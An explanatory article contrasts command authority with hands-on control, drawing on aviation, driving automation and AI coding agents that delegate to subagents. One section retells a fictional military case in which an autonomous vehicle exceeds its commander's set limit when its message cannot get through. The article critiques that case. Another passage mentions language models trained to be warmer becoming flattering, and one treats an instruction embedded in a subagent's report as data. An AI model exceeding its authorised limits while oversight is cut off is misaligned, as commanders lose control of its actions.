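# Separating command authority from hands-on control in human and AI teams

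## What command authority and hands-on control are

Command authority is the right to decide what happens in a task and to overrule whoever is carrying it out. Hands-on control is carrying out the task moment by moment, by steering, typing or, where an AI system does the work, issuing commands to other software. One person often has both, but aviation law treats them as separable. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets out the rules of the air in *Annex 2* (2024). The pilot in command is responsible for operating the aircraft by those rules "whether manipulating the controls or not".

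A companion rule gives the same person "final authority as to the disposition of the aircraft while in command". The pilot in command may even depart from the rules where safety makes it absolutely necessary. The aircraft's operator, usually an airline, appoints the pilot in command; in general aviation the owner does. The definition of pilot in command does not mention steering, but ICAO's definition of a remote pilot, who flies an unmanned aircraft from a separate station, includes manipulating the flight controls.

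### Two pilots on an ordinary flight

On an airline flight with two pilots, the captain is normally the pilot in command and the other pilot is the first officer. Before departure the captain settles which of them will fly. That person becomes the pilot flying. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) defines the role, in *Standard Operating Procedures and Pilot Monitoring Duties for Flight Deck Crewmembers* (2017), as the pilot "controlling the path of the aircraft at any given time". The other is the pilot monitoring, who watches the aircraft and its systems, calls out deviations from the intended flight path and intervenes if necessary. Most crews trade these duties on each leg, according to the trade magazine Twin and Turbine (2017), and the captain typically flies the first. A day's return trip then looks like this:

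| Role | Outbound leg | Return leg |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot in command | Captain | Captain |
| Pilot flying | Captain | First officer |
| Pilot monitoring | First officer | Captain |

Suppose a storm closes the destination airport on the return leg. The captain decides to divert, and the first officer turns the aircraft. If the captain prefers to fly the landing, the two pilots swap roles with a spoken assignment and acceptance. This transfers control to the captain, who has command authority throughout.

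The pilot flying an aircraft is still flying it when the autopilot is on. FAA's *Roles and Responsibilities for Pilot Flying (PF) and Pilot Monitoring (PM)* (2015), a safety alert to airlines, asked them to state in their manuals that at any moment one pilot is flying and one is monitoring, and that the pilot flying is always engaged in flying, "even when the aircraft is under autopilot control". If the pilot flying needs to attend to something else, they should first hand control of the aircraft to the other pilot. The agency's later guidance, *Flightpath Management* (2022), counts any adjustment of the aircraft's path or energy as control, whether made by hand or through the automatic systems. It also warns airlines that policies dealing only with the use of automation can shift responsibility for the flight path onto the equipment, when it should remain with the pilots at all times.

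A person can have a duty to intervene without having final authority over where the aircraft goes. On the outbound leg, the first officer monitors the captain's flying. The captain outranks everyone on board, but the FAA still expects the first officer to be ready and able to step in.

### Authority, ability, responsibility and control

Researchers who design automated vehicles needed a vocabulary that applied to machines as well as captains. Flemisch, Heesen and colleagues (2012) built one from four concepts in *Towards a dynamic balance between humans and automation*.

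Control, in their sense, means influencing a situation so that it develops, or stays, as the controlling party prefers. This normally requires a loop of perceiving, choosing an action and acting. A driver who looks away from the road has broken that loop, even with both hands on the wheel. Ability is the means or skill to run the loop, including resources such as time and tools, so an expert driver with a tenth of a second to respond lacks the ability to avoid a crash. Authority is what a party may and may not do, which the system's designer usually fixes in advance. Someone assigns responsibility beforehand to motivate certain actions, and others judge afterwards who must answer for the result. The responsibility a person feels can differ from the responsibility by which others judge them.

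Their notion of authority is wider than command authority. They divide it into "control authority", which is permission to carry out a certain share of the task, and "control change authority", which is permission to change how the task is shared. The captain's right to take the aircraft back from the first officer is control change authority, as is most of what command authority means in practice. Control authority is closer to what software engineers call scope, the set of actions and resources open to a party. An AI agent that may edit a file has scope over that file, but does not necessarily have permission to decide who else edits it.

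In everyday speech, people also say "control" when they mean authority. *Joining the blunt and the pointy end of the spear* (Flemisch, Abbink and colleagues, 2019) notes that engineers mostly reserve "shared control" for physical influence on the same object, as when two people carry a table. If a third person walks alongside calling out "turn around" or "let me first open the door", and the carriers obey every word, that person may seem to share control too. The paper recommends that anyone who extends the term to spoken guidance say that they are doing so. It treats authority as a prerequisite for control, so authority should be in place before anyone acts.

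The four concepts come with a requirement of consistency, which Flemisch and colleagues put as two limits. Authority should not exceed ability, and responsibility should not exceed authority:

responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

The quantities are portions of the control task. A party that must answer for braking should also be permitted and able to brake. They think it would be unfair to hold a party responsible for something it lacks the authority or ability to do, and unwise to give it authority without ability. They add that whoever had more control should carry more of the responsibility. If that party is a machine, the responsibility falls on the people and organisations behind it.

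The captain on the return leg is a hard case for this last addition, since the first officer has the controls but the captain still answers for the flight. The two limits still hold because they compare responsibility with the control that a party may and can exercise, and the captain may take the controls at any time and knows how to fly the aircraft. The arrangement depends on the captain keeping both that authority and that ability. A captain who has lost track of the aircraft's state is still legally responsible for the flight but less able to meet that responsibility.

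Flemisch and colleagues describe a car from HAVEit, a European research project on automated driving, as an example of a consistent arrangement between person and machine. In normal traffic, both the driver and the automation can drive. Only the driver may switch between levels of automation, though the car may suggest a switch. When a sensor degrades, the most automated mode becomes unavailable, so the automation's permission shrinks along with its ability.

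The same car becomes inconsistent in an emergency. When a hazard appears too suddenly for a human to react, the automation takes over to resolve it, but the driver keeps the right to take control back despite being unable to respond in time. The designers accepted this mismatch because liability law and regulation required that a driver could always override the car. The inconsistency would be more extreme if an automated system did all the driving while the human bore all the responsibility.

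### The billing fault

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools and acting on real systems. Its principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. Suppose an engineer at a company asks a coding agent to fix a fault that charges some customers twice. The agent traces the fault partly to the program code and partly to the database. It keeps the code work and gives the database work to a second agent. An agent that divides up a task is called an orchestrator, and an agent that receives a part is called a subagent. *MS-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of such delegation, notes that coding tools such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor support this pattern. Several subagents can run at once.

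| Moment | Who commands | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer describes the fault | Engineer | No agent yet |
| The coding agent reads and edits the billing code | Engineer | Coding agent |
| The coding agent writes instructions for the subagent | Engineer over the whole task; coding agent over the subagent | Coding agent |
| The subagent corrects database records | As above | Subagent on the database, coding agent on the code |
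| The subagent returns its result | Engineer over the whole task | Coding agent |
| The engineer accepts or rejects the fix | Engineer | Engineer |

In the middle rows, the coding agent both takes and gives orders. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's account of how its AI model Claude should behave, says that when Claude directs subagents, it relates to them as an operator or user would, so they should give weight to its instructions. The subagents' output counts as information, not as commands. If the database subagent's report ended with an instruction to delete the old invoices, the coding agent should weigh that instruction as a fact about the report.

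The coding agent's authority over the subagent is delegated to it by the engineer. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) arrange the parties in layers, from the human user through the organisation that deploys the agent, the orchestrator and its subagents to the tools and databases. They hold that legitimate authority comes from the user, and that every later action should be traceable to what the user delegated and stay within it. The deploying organisation also sets policies, so the engineer may ask for something the company forbids. Surapani and colleagues use "principal" for the parties in every layer, including subagents and databases, which is much broader than the sense used above.

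The layers matter because the credentials in use do not show who is in command. In an ordinary application, a logged-in person clicks a button and the program checks that person's permissions. In the billing case, the engineer made the request, the subagent chose the database command, and the surrounding software may hold the password. Surapani and colleagues would therefore have a system check "whose authority is exercised, for what task, through which delegation chain", since a valid password shows none of these. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) makes the related point that delegating a job takes more than splitting it into parts, because somebody must also assign the authority and responsibility that go with each part.

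The engineer's position resembles the captain's on the return leg, but the engineer sees less. A captain sits beside the first officer and sees the same instruments. *SemaClaw* (2026), a design for personal AI agents, describes an orchestrator that passes the task to a subagent as a written prompt and receives only the result, without the intermediate reasoning. This keeps that reasoning from filling up the orchestrator's working text, but it also means that the engineer may have full authority over the database repair and be unable to see it while it is under way. Under the consistency requirement, this is a weakness because the engineer is responsible for the work and has the authority to stop it, but might not know when to do so.

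### Who drives at Level 2 and Level 3

Cars raise the same question of who is acting. *J3016* (2021), a standard from the engineering body SAE International, defines driving as the real-time work of steering, managing speed, watching the surroundings and responding to them. The definition excludes choosing the destination. At Level 2, the car steers and manages its speed, while the driver does the rest of that work and supervises the car throughout. The human is therefore still driving, much as a pilot flying is still flying with the autopilot on. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language gloss on the standard, counts anyone whom the system requires to pay attention as driving. At Level 3, the car does all of the driving in the conditions it was designed for, such as dense motorway traffic. The person may look away but must be ready to take over when the car issues a request, for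 example at a crash scene it cannot handle. The car can keep driving for at least several seconds after the request.

### Nobody in control, or two parties at once

Each of these arrangements works only while the parties agree on who is doing what. Flemisch and colleagues describe two ways this agreement can break down. In a control deficit, the driver believes the car is steering while the car's software registers the driver as steering, so nobody steers. In a control surplus, both act as though they had control, and their inputs conflict. A deficit can begin when the driver presses a button to hand over the steering and assumes the handover is complete, although the car may be unable to accept it.

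They judge a deficit of control to be more dangerous than a surplus in highly automated driving, because a car without enough control may crash. A surplus mainly annoys the driver, and the car can resolve it fairly easily by yielding. The FAA requires exactly one pilot to be flying at any moment, which rules out both failures on paper.

Both failures can happen in the billing case too. The subagent might prepare a correction to the database and return it, expecting the coding agent to apply it, while the coding agent assumes from the returned result that the records are already correct, so the customers never get their money back. Or the engineer, tired of waiting, might open the database and refund the customers by hand while the subagent is issuing the same refunds. The ranking from the car may not apply to this second failure. A driver who fights the automation can feel it through the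 steering wheel, but two parties who write to the same database may each see their own change succeed, and the company pays every refund twice.

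## Whether to give the two roles to different parties

Airlines combine command authority and hands-on control when the captain flies and separate them when the first officer does. Both arrangements occur every day, often with the same crew, so accident records allow a rough comparison. Separating the roles looks safer in those records, though by less than the headline figures suggest.

### Who was flying when things went wrong

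The largest such comparison is Becker and Ayton's *Effects of Flight Crew Role Assignment on Aviation Accidents and Incidents* (2024), which covers airline accidents and incidents worldwide from 2000 to 2020. They excluded events involving two aircraft, events that their database attributed solely to a technical fault, and accidents on the taxiway, where the captain nearly always steers. They could tell who was flying in 841 of the remaining 2,293 events.

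| Type of event | Captain flying | First officer flying | Captain's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hull losses (aircraft beyond repair) | 163 | 41 | 79.9% |
| Serious incidents | 394 | 184 | 68.2% |
| Incidents | 40 | 19 | 67.8% |
| All | 597 | 244 | 71.0% |

The captain was flying in almost two and a half times as many of the events as the first officer, although the two pilots normally take turns and each should be flying in about half. Of the 5,318 people who died, 4,079 were on flights with the captain at the controls. Those flights had more fatal accidents (72 against 18), but the accidents were not deadlier on average. The captain's share was above 65% in every region of the world and rose over the two decades, even though airlines trained crews in teamwork throughout.

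### Testing the count

Investigators do not have to record who was flying, so Becker and Ayton could establish it in only 36.6% of the events. To cancel the imbalance in those events, the first officer would have to have been flying in about 62% of the others. Becker and Ayton give no reason to expect that, but they cannot rule it out.

The comparison also depends on captains and first officers flying equally often. Becker and Ayton checked this using collisions with birds and other wildlife, which should be equally likely whoever is flying. In the 30 collisions where they could identify the pilot flying, it was the captain 14 times and the first officer 16 times. This fits an even split, but with a sample of 30, captains could plausibly have flown anywhere from about 28% to 66% of the time.

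A more serious problem is how to count the 110 events in which the roles changed. In 55 of them, one pilot announced a change of control, and in 52 of those the captain took over from the first officer. In the other 55, both pilots used the controls at once, although procedures require a monitoring pilot who wants to intervene to announce "I have control". Their inputs were in the same direction in 33 of these events and in opposite directions in 22. Becker and Ayton counted the captain as the pilot flying in all the events with simultaneous inputs. After an announced change, they counted the pilot whose inputs mattered for the outcome. For example, if the first officer bounced a landing and the captain took over and crashed, they counted the captain as the pilot flying.

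This rule adds to the captain's total some events that began while the first officer was flying. As a check, Becker and Ayton reassigned to the first officer all 107 role-change events they had counted as the captain flying, which left 490 events for captains and 351 for first officers. This overcorrects, because the captain had been flying from the start in 13 of the 107. Counting by who was flying before any change gives 506 events for captains and 335 for first officers, so the captain's share is 60%. Becker and Ayton conclude that role changes do not explain much of the effect. But on this count, about half of the excess over an even split disappears, and none of it would remain if captains really flew 60% of the time. That is unlikely because airlines usually have pilots alternate, but 30 wildlife strikes are too few to rule it out.

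Captains may also fly the harder legs. Some airlines and regulators require this in very low visibility or at demanding airports such as Funchal, and a captain can choose to keep a difficult landing. Bird strike data would not show this. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) faced the same problem in *A Review of Flightcrew-Involved, Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers* (1994), which covered 37 major accidents between 1978 and 1990. The captain had been flying in 30 of them. The Board then excluded 22 accidents in which bad weather, a mistake during taxiing or a late takeover might have put the captain at the controls. The captain had been flying in 13 of the remaining 15. This comparison is cleaner than the later one, but the sample is very small, and the Board declined to draw any conclusion from the imbalance.

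Becker and Ayton also judged whether the crew could have prevented each event, with Becker, an airline pilot, deciding where the investigators had not. If the crew could not have prevented an event, it should hardly matter who was flying, so the captain's share of these events should be close to half. This holds for hull losses, where the captain was flying in 9 of the unpreventable ones and the first officer in 10, compared with 149 and 30 of the preventable ones. Among serious incidents, however, the captain was flying in 33 of the 48 unpreventable ones, almost exactly the same share as among the preventable ones. This may be partly because some captains took over after something broke. Still, the evidence that having the captain fly is itself harmful is considerably stronger for hull losses than for serious incidents.

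### An overloaded captain or a silent first officer

One of the two main explanations researchers have proposed is that flying takes up attention the captain needs for making decisions. In a NASA simulator experiment cited by the NTSB, captains who were also flying took longer to decide whether to shut down a malfunctioning engine. In the 37 accidents the NTSB itself studied, the most common kind of poor tactical decision was a flying captain's failure to change plans when the situation called for it, often by not breaking off a bad approach. Jentsch and colleagues (1999), whose work Becker and Ayton summarise, studied 221 incident reports from US airlines. The captain was flying in 64% of them, and captains lost track of the situation more often when flying than when monitoring.

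The other explanation is that when the captain flies, the pilot who should catch the captain's mistakes is a subordinate, and usually a less experienced one. The NTSB found failures to monitor or challenge in 31 of the 37 accidents it studied. Of the 70 such failures, 53 let through an error that the Board judged to be a cause of the accident. The Board could not tell whether the monitoring pilot had missed the error or had noticed it and kept quiet. A failure to act is especially awkward to challenge, because there is no obvious moment to speak up and the first officer can always hope that the captain is about to act.

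A simulator study by Behrend and Dehais (2020), also summarised by Becker and Ayton, comes closer to isolating this second cause. In it, 62 airline pilots faced a landing approach with a tailwind that should have made them abandon the landing, but only about half did. Rank made no significant difference to the decision among the pilots who were flying, but among those monitoring, captains called off the landing more often than first officers.

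*Role Playing* (Werfelman, 2018), written for the Flight Safety Foundation, reports on a 2018 review by Beveridge and colleagues. The review covered 18 studies, 16 of which found that role assignment was related to how well crews performed. It separates two explanations, a first officer's inexperience and deference to rank. An inexperienced monitor may misjudge a risk or how much time is left, while a deferential one sees the problem but says nothing. The reviewers also pointed out that airline captains are unusual among commanders in taking the controls themselves. Ship captains, control-centre supervisors, military commanders and incident commanders in software operations mostly leave the controls to others. Nuclear plant supervisors have to step back from operating the equipment to keep an overview.

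Not every study agrees. Boss (2012) found no association in 50 major US accidents. Orlady (1982) found that some kinds of incident were more common when the captain was flying, and others, including landing incidents, when the first officer was flying. Becker and Ayton expected to see more bad teamwork when the captain flew, but found this only among hull losses. Deference may not fully explain the monitoring problem either, since *Flight crew teamwork and decision-making* (Becker, 2024), a doctoral thesis that includes surveys of pilots, found that pilots were generally reluctant to take the controls away from a colleague.

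### The monitored approach

If a flying captain is the problem, the captain can hand over the controls when the work gets hard. By 1992, at least one major European airline required this, in a procedure called the "monitored approach". The first officer flies from the start of the descent down to decision altitude, the height at which the crew must either see the runway or climb away, regardless of who was flying before. The captain is then free to watch the approach and judge whether to continue it. Becker and Ayton describe the procedure but give no accident rates for airlines that use it, so its safety benefit is only inferred from the studies of causes.

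Sexton (2004) recommended that a captain who is flying hand control to the first officer when the workload becomes high, but pilots tend to do the opposite. In Becker and Ayton's events, only 3 of the 55 announced changes were from captain to first officer. Crews announced changes more often when the aircraft had a fault or an emergency (11.4% of events, compared with 6.0% otherwise), and there too the captain almost always took over. Becker and Ayton suggest that captains may distrust the first officer's flying or feel that the person responsible for the flight should be flying it.

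One reform they consider is to have the captain monitor on every flight, but they warn that captains who never fly may lose the skill. Their alternative is to train both pilots to a captain's standard and have them swap both command and control on each leg, so that the monitoring pilot is always in command and both stay in practice.

### Commanding a machine

First officers are licensed pilots, but Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, argue for a similar division of roles when the subordinate is a military robot. They object to "meaningful human control", a standard from the debate over autonomous weapons, which they take to mean that an operator directly oversees a system and can intervene in its actions. In their view, requiring this gives up much of what makes an autonomous machine useful, because an enemy can jam the operator's radio link and a machine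 that waits for a person loses its advantage in speed. They also think the standard misdescribes how armed forces assign responsibility, which is through command.

The proposed model is mission command, a doctrine with Prussian origins. The commander sets out the purpose, the intended result and the acceptable risk, and subordinates work out the method. In a human and AI team, the commander keeps authority over the mission and answers for its outcome, while the machine controls the execution within limits.

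They illustrate this with a fictional story. An uncrewed vehicle has to carry a wounded soldier to a field hospital, and offers the commander three routes. The commander picks a partly hidden one, tells the vehicle to put concealment before speed, and orders it to send a recommendation if leaving the route would add more than 5% to the journey time. On the way, dust makes the vehicle easier to see, so it slows down, adding 2–3% to the journey time, and reports this. Then a fallen tree blocks the route. The detour would add 7%, so the vehicle messages the commander, but the message does not get through. The vehicle takes the detour anyway. The commander receives the news partway through and approves.

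Hepworth and colleagues present the detour as the initiative one would want from a good subordinate, but the machine also exceeded its commander's limit at the one moment when the commander could not object. Because they wrote the story, its good outcome is no evidence that a real vehicle would choose well. The spoken order included no instructions for a failed link, although unreliable links are one of their main reasons for preferring command to control. They do list communication and more capable machines among the requirements for making the idea work. They also acknowledge that researchers have measured shared understanding only from the human side and have no accepted way to check whether the machine has understood the order. The paper makes a reasonable case for dividing the roles where continuous control is impossible, but offers no data on whether this is safer.

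### What people want to hand over

Unlike soldiers, who work under a doctrine, most people who use AI agents decide for themselves what to delegate. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, surveyed 289 US adults between April and July 2026 about 45 everyday and work tasks. Each person rated nine tasks, one from each area of life, by how much of the task they wanted the AI to do, from 0 (none) to 4 (all). The average rating was highest for travel (2.40) and lowest for mental health and emotional support (1.51). Respondents wanted the AI to do the entire task in 15.0% of ratings and none of it in 16.0%.

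People wanted the AI to do more if they trusted it more, and less if they worried that automation would make life less fulfilling. How much they thought a task needed collaboration with the AI made no measurable difference once the researchers controlled for other factors. For example, someone may want to stay closely involved in planning a trip and still want the agent to make all the bookings. Wheeler and colleagues therefore treat doing the work and having authority over it as separate dimensions of delegation.

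The survey's evidence that people want to keep authority is weaker. It describes a preference for "bounded autonomy", in which the AI does much of the work and a person approves the important steps. One respondent wanted an agent that arranges appointments to "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". But only 8.8% of the 2,156 usable written answers explicitly kept a right to review, approve or override, while 48.0% asked the AI to carry out the task itself. The question was how the AI should do the task, so many people may have taken their final say for granted. Others may not have thought about it. The tasks were also hypothetical, and most of the respondents already knew AI well. The survey shows that people differ widely in how much of the execution they will hand over, but not how firmly they would insist on the final say.

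### Sharing the controls instead

The main alternative to dividing the roles is to keep the responsible person at the controls and have the machine act on the controls too. de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022) based *Shared control versus traded control in driving* on a decade of their classroom debates on the subject. Driver and automation take turns in traded control and do the same task together in shared control. In the version of shared control debated in the paper, a motor in the steering wheel nudges the driver towards the path the car has computed. The driver can follow or resist the push, and can always feel which way the automation is steering.

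Abbink argues that the driver and the automation should share control of the steering as long as the driver is responsible for the automation's failures. He says that people lose track of the road when they only supervise, whereas a driver who is already steering can correct a mistake immediately. In one simulator study, the automation failed without warning just before a bend. Drivers who had been sharing control stayed in their lane, while all the drivers who had let the car steer ran off the road.

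De Winter replies that such failures are rare and that keeping a human in the loop keeps human error in it too. Shared control improves lane-keeping only slightly. In one study the average distance from the centre of a narrow lane fell from 8.7 to 7.4 centimetres, and drivers also sped up when they had the guidance. His strongest numbers come from a simulator experiment on swerving to avoid a pedestrian. He assumes automation that steers correctly in 99% of emergencies and into oncoming traffic in the other 1%. For every 1,000 emergencies, he then expects the following collisions:

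| Who steers in the emergency | Expected collisions |
|---|---|
| Automation alone | 10 |
| Shared, with strong guidance | 55 |
| Shared, with weak guidance | 228 |

The 99% figure is an assumption, and the automation could steer alone only because the experiment disconnected the driver's wheel. The results show that a person can spoil a good emergency manoeuvre, but they don't establish that traded control is safer on an ordinary drive.

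Petermeijer argues that the answer to the dispute depends on how complex the surroundings are. On a motorway, the automation can usually detect problems in advance and warn the driver early, so taking turns works well. Where the automation's limits are hard to predict, as in many city streets, the driver should already be sharing the steering. In the most complex traffic, even shared control may have to be replaced by manual driving. De Winter and colleagues call this account hypothetical, and few experiments have compared the two designs directly.

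The cockpit events show a risk of sharing control. In the 22 cases of opposing inputs, two people acted on the same aircraft without agreeing how to divide the work. In the shared-control car, each side can detect the other's push and respond to it. The engineer and the subagent in the billing case could issue the same refunds twice because neither had such a signal, so dividing the work between them is the safer starting point.

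### When an AI agent has the controls

When an engineer directs a coding agent, the engineer has authority and watches while the agent does the work. This arrangement did better in the accident records, and part of the reason applies here too. The engineer can reject the agent's mistaken fix without having to challenge a superior and risk their career.

If the roles were swapped, so that the engineer wrote the code and an AI system reviewed it, the reviewer would have no promotion to lose by objecting, unlike the silent first officer. But it may still be too agreeable. Wheeler and colleagues cite research in which training language models to be warmer made them less reliable and more inclined to flatter.

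The workload argument for separating the roles applies to an engineer working with AI agents only if the engineer uses the freed attention to supervise. A captain who hands over the controls has only one first officer and one aircraft to watch, whereas an engineer who no longer has to type can start five more agents. The engineer may then have less attention for each agent than a captain has for the flight while also flying the aircraft.

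The captain's ability to monitor transfers worst. Captains are usually the more experienced pilots, but the engineer may know less about the database than the agent does, and also sees less of the work than a captain does. The engineer's position resembles that of the inexperienced monitor in Beveridge's review, except that the engineer is also in command. Being in command removes the fear of speaking up, but it doesn't help the engineer notice what is wrong. People are also poor at watching automation that rarely fails.

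Captains also keep their skill by flying every other leg. An engineer who delegates all the repairs gets no such practice, so Becker and Ayton's worry about captains who never fly applies more strongly here. The accident ratios do not transfer at all, because they come from comparing two arrangements of the same two licensed pilots. Having an agent type the commands instead of the engineer also changes who does the work and how well it is done. If the agent writes bad database commands, the divided arrangement would be worse than an engineer working alone, however attentively the engineer watched.

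## Who has the last word

Two parties who divide a job can disagree about it. Suppose the engineer tells the coding agent to stop issuing refunds, but stopping halfway would leave some customers unpaid. One decision has to prevail, and there are three main rules for choosing it. Under the first, a person always has the last word. Under the second, the last word goes to whichever party can act well at that moment, even if that is a machine. Under the third, it depends on the subject, so each party has the last word on some matters.

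### Three rules for a disagreement

Charles Billings, a NASA researcher, argued in 1991 that humans should have the last word, under the name "human-centred automation". He started from the premise that the pilot bears ultimate responsibility for the flight's safety, and concluded that the pilot must be in command. He did not think a legal title was enough, and most of his other principles describe what command requires in practice. The pilot has to be involved in the flight, know what the automation is doing and be able to monitor it.

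The European Cockpit Association and the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations jointly hold that AI should give pilots options rather than directives, and that pilots must always be able to override it (de Vos, 2026, *AI Must Support, Not Replace*). They argue that an AI system works only within the conditions its designers planned for and may fail outside them without warning, whereas a pilot may notice that something looks wrong even when the data look normal. They also want authority to match accountability, so that people who must answer for a flight have enough control over the systems they use and understand them well enough.

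Toshiyuki Inagaki and Thomas Sheridan, who built a probability model of when a machine should take over, reject the idea that a human should always have the last word, because a person may have too little time to respond or may not respond at all. Flemisch and colleagues say that authority should not exceed ability. Taken literally, that limit would also take the last word from a driver who cannot react in time. The HAVEit designers accepted this mismatch between authority and ability for legal reasons. But someone has to judge who is able, and if the machine makes that judgement, it also decides when the person's authority ends.

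On Airbus airliners, the pilot decides where the aircraft goes, but in normal operation the flight computers hold it within fixed limits on bank, pitch and load, however hard the pilot pulls. Boeing 777 pilots can push through that aircraft's limits by using more force. Aviation law also gives different parties authority over different decisions. Blanks, Cook and colleagues point out in *Roles and Responsibilities for Operational Control*, a white paper for the standards body ASTM International, that US rules let only the pilot in command break the rules in an emergency. The airline that employs the pilot has no such right, even though it has authority over starting and ending the flight.

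### Two orders over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo aircraft were converging at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. Both carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that works out an escape manoeuvre and announces it to the crew. The units on two converging aircraft exchange signals so that one crew is ordered to climb and the other to descend. In Zurich, one air traffic controller was covering two workstations while his colleague rested, and he noticed the conflict late.

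Germany's Federal Bureau of Aircraft Accident Investigation reconstructed the last minute in its 2004 report:

| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 43 | The controller orders the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | TCAS orders the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeats his order to the Tupolev |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew begin to report that they are descending on a TCAS order |
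| 0 | The aircraft collide |

The Boeing's crew followed TCAS. In the Tupolev, the co-pilot pointed out that the TCAS command was to climb, and the pilot in command answered that the controller was guiding them down. The crew kept descending, and all 71 people on the two aircraft died.

The Tupolev's pilots had the last word, as Billings and the pilots' associations would want, but the controller and TCAS gave them opposite orders, and they had no clear rule for which to follow. The investigators listed the controller's late reaction and the crew's descent against the TCAS order among the immediate causes. They also found that the international rules on TCAS, and the national rules and manuals based on them, were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev's operations manual described following air traffic control as the most important protection against a collision and TCAS as an additional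 aid.

TCAS was better placed than the controller to decide one thing, whether each aircraft should climb or descend. The TCAS units on the two aircraft had coordinated their orders, and the controller did not know that they had issued any. In October 2002 the German investigators recommended requiring pilots to follow TCAS even against a controller's instruction. ICAO changed its procedures accordingly the next year. A controller must not try to redirect an aircraft responding to a TCAS order, and resumes responsibility for separating it from others once the conflict is over. A pilot may still disobey TCAS if following it would endanger the aircraft.

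Under the new rule, who has the last word therefore depends on both subject and time. The rule also fits poorly with the associations' position that machines should give pilots options rather than directives. TCAS issues directives, and a list of options would be of little use to a crew with 36 seconds left. The two do not strictly conflict, because the associations' position concerns AI, whereas TCAS follows fixed logic that engineers can test in advance. But the accident shows that a right to override can coexist with a duty to obey the machine by default, and that in some emergencies the duty matters more.

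### When the pilot cannot answer

The aircraft electronics maker Garmin sells Autoland, a system that lands a small aircraft when its pilot can't. A passenger can start it with a button, and it can also start automatically if it detects signs that the pilot is incapacitated. It then selects an airport, announces the landing by radio, lands and stops the engine. A pilot who recovers can switch it off by disconnecting the autopilot.

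Autoland first landed an aircraft in a real emergency on 20 December 2025, when it brought a Beechcraft King Air down safely near Denver, Colorado. The aircraft, carrying two pilots and no passengers, had lost cabin pressure, and the system engaged. Its automated radio message announced "pilot incapacitation", although both pilots had put on oxygen masks and were conscious. The operator, Buffalo River Aviation, said afterwards that the pilots had chosen to leave the system on because the situation was unpredictable.

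Autoland assigns control according to ability but leaves the final decision to a person who is fit to make it. In Colorado, it wrongly treated the pilots as incapacitated, but the mistake was tolerable because they could have cancelled the landing. If they had been unconscious, a rule requiring human consent before any transfer of control would have left nobody flying the aircraft.

The hard case between these two is a pilot whose judgement is impaired by lack of oxygen. Pilots can fail to notice this impairment, so one who feels well might switch off the system that is saving the aircraft. Locking the pilot out would prevent this, but it would also stop a healthy pilot from taking back control after a false alarm. Autoland's designers accepted the risk that a confused pilot might switch it off. That seems reasonable for a system that cannot examine the pilot, though one successful landing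 with two alert pilots does not test the choice.

### Responsible without being able

In both cases the law holds the pilot in command responsible for the flight, whatever the automation does. Amy Pritchett, head of aerospace engineering at Penn State University, objected to the consequences at a 2026 conference. She said that a pilot can delegate authority to an automated system and take it back, but "cannot delegate responsibility for the safe outcome" (Aerospace America, 2026). The pilot therefore remains responsible for each new task given to the automation, despite no longer performing it.

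Pritchett thinks this would matter less if people could supervise well. But people are poor at watching for rare failures, a point she traces to a 1951 National Research Council report, and most automated systems cannot detect that they are reaching their limits and call for help. The supervisor has to spot the problem, often with incomplete information, and then take over using skills weakened by lack of practice. Pritchett would leave responsibility with the pilot, but she wants systems to report what they are doing and call for help in time, so that the pilot is better able to meet that responsibility.

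Pritchett also objected to using accident records as proof that people are the weak part of the system. A technical problem occurs on roughly 20% of normal airline flights, and the pilots usually handle it without difficulty. Accident records include pilots' failures to save the aircraft but not their many successes.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish gave the complaint its best-known name in her 2019 article *Moral Crumple Zones*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's analogy, the human operator of an automated system absorbs the blame when it fails, even if the operator had only limited control over what happened. This protects the system and the reputation of those who built it.

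One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people aboard. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots responded with control inputs that stalled the aircraft. Much of the public discussion focused on pilot error. Elish drew attention to the design and training that had left the crew with little practice at flying by hand at high altitude, and then returned the aircraft to them without warning. The case is an imperfect example of missing control, because the aircraft could still fly and the pilots had full use of the controls, but they lacked ability in Flemisch and colleagues' sense of the word.

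### Why name someone anyway

Someone may still need to be responsible when people have little control. Blanks and colleagues use "accountability" only for the obligation to answer for an action, and think that only a person or an organisation can have it. They expect it to stay with the aircraft's operator, because the operator chooses, configures and maintains the automation and writes the procedures for using it.

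They compare this with maintenance. An airline may send an engine to an outside repair shop, and although its own staff may never touch the work, it must still make sure that the shop follows the approved procedures. The airline has almost no hands-on control during the repair, but it has a great deal of influence beforehand, when it picks the shop and sets the standard, and afterwards, when it inspects the result. Holding the airline responsible for the engine gives it a reason to use that influence. If responsibility required control at the moment of failure, an organisation could escape responsibility by delegating more.

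The argument is strong for organisations but weaker for the individual at the controls, who may have had no say in which system to buy or how to configure it. Even for organisations, Blanks and colleagues make it conditional on the operator having some way to oversee and guide the automation, some insight into how it makes decisions, and a clear account from the manufacturer of what it can and cannot do. An airline can audit a repair shop, so the comparison fails if the airline cannot examine the automation in a similar way.

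After the Überlingen collision, both the controller and his managers were blamed. In 2004 a man who had lost his wife and two children on the Tupolev killed the controller. Three years later a Swiss court convicted four employees of the air traffic control company, three of them managers who received suspended prison sentences, and acquitted four others. The managers had a say in whether one person should cover two workstations, though they gave no orders to either aircraft that night.

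The same distinction would apply to the billing fault. The company chose the coding agent and gave it a database password, so it can fairly be held responsible for a bad repair that no employee saw. Whether the engineer should share the blame depends on what the engineer could see and stop.

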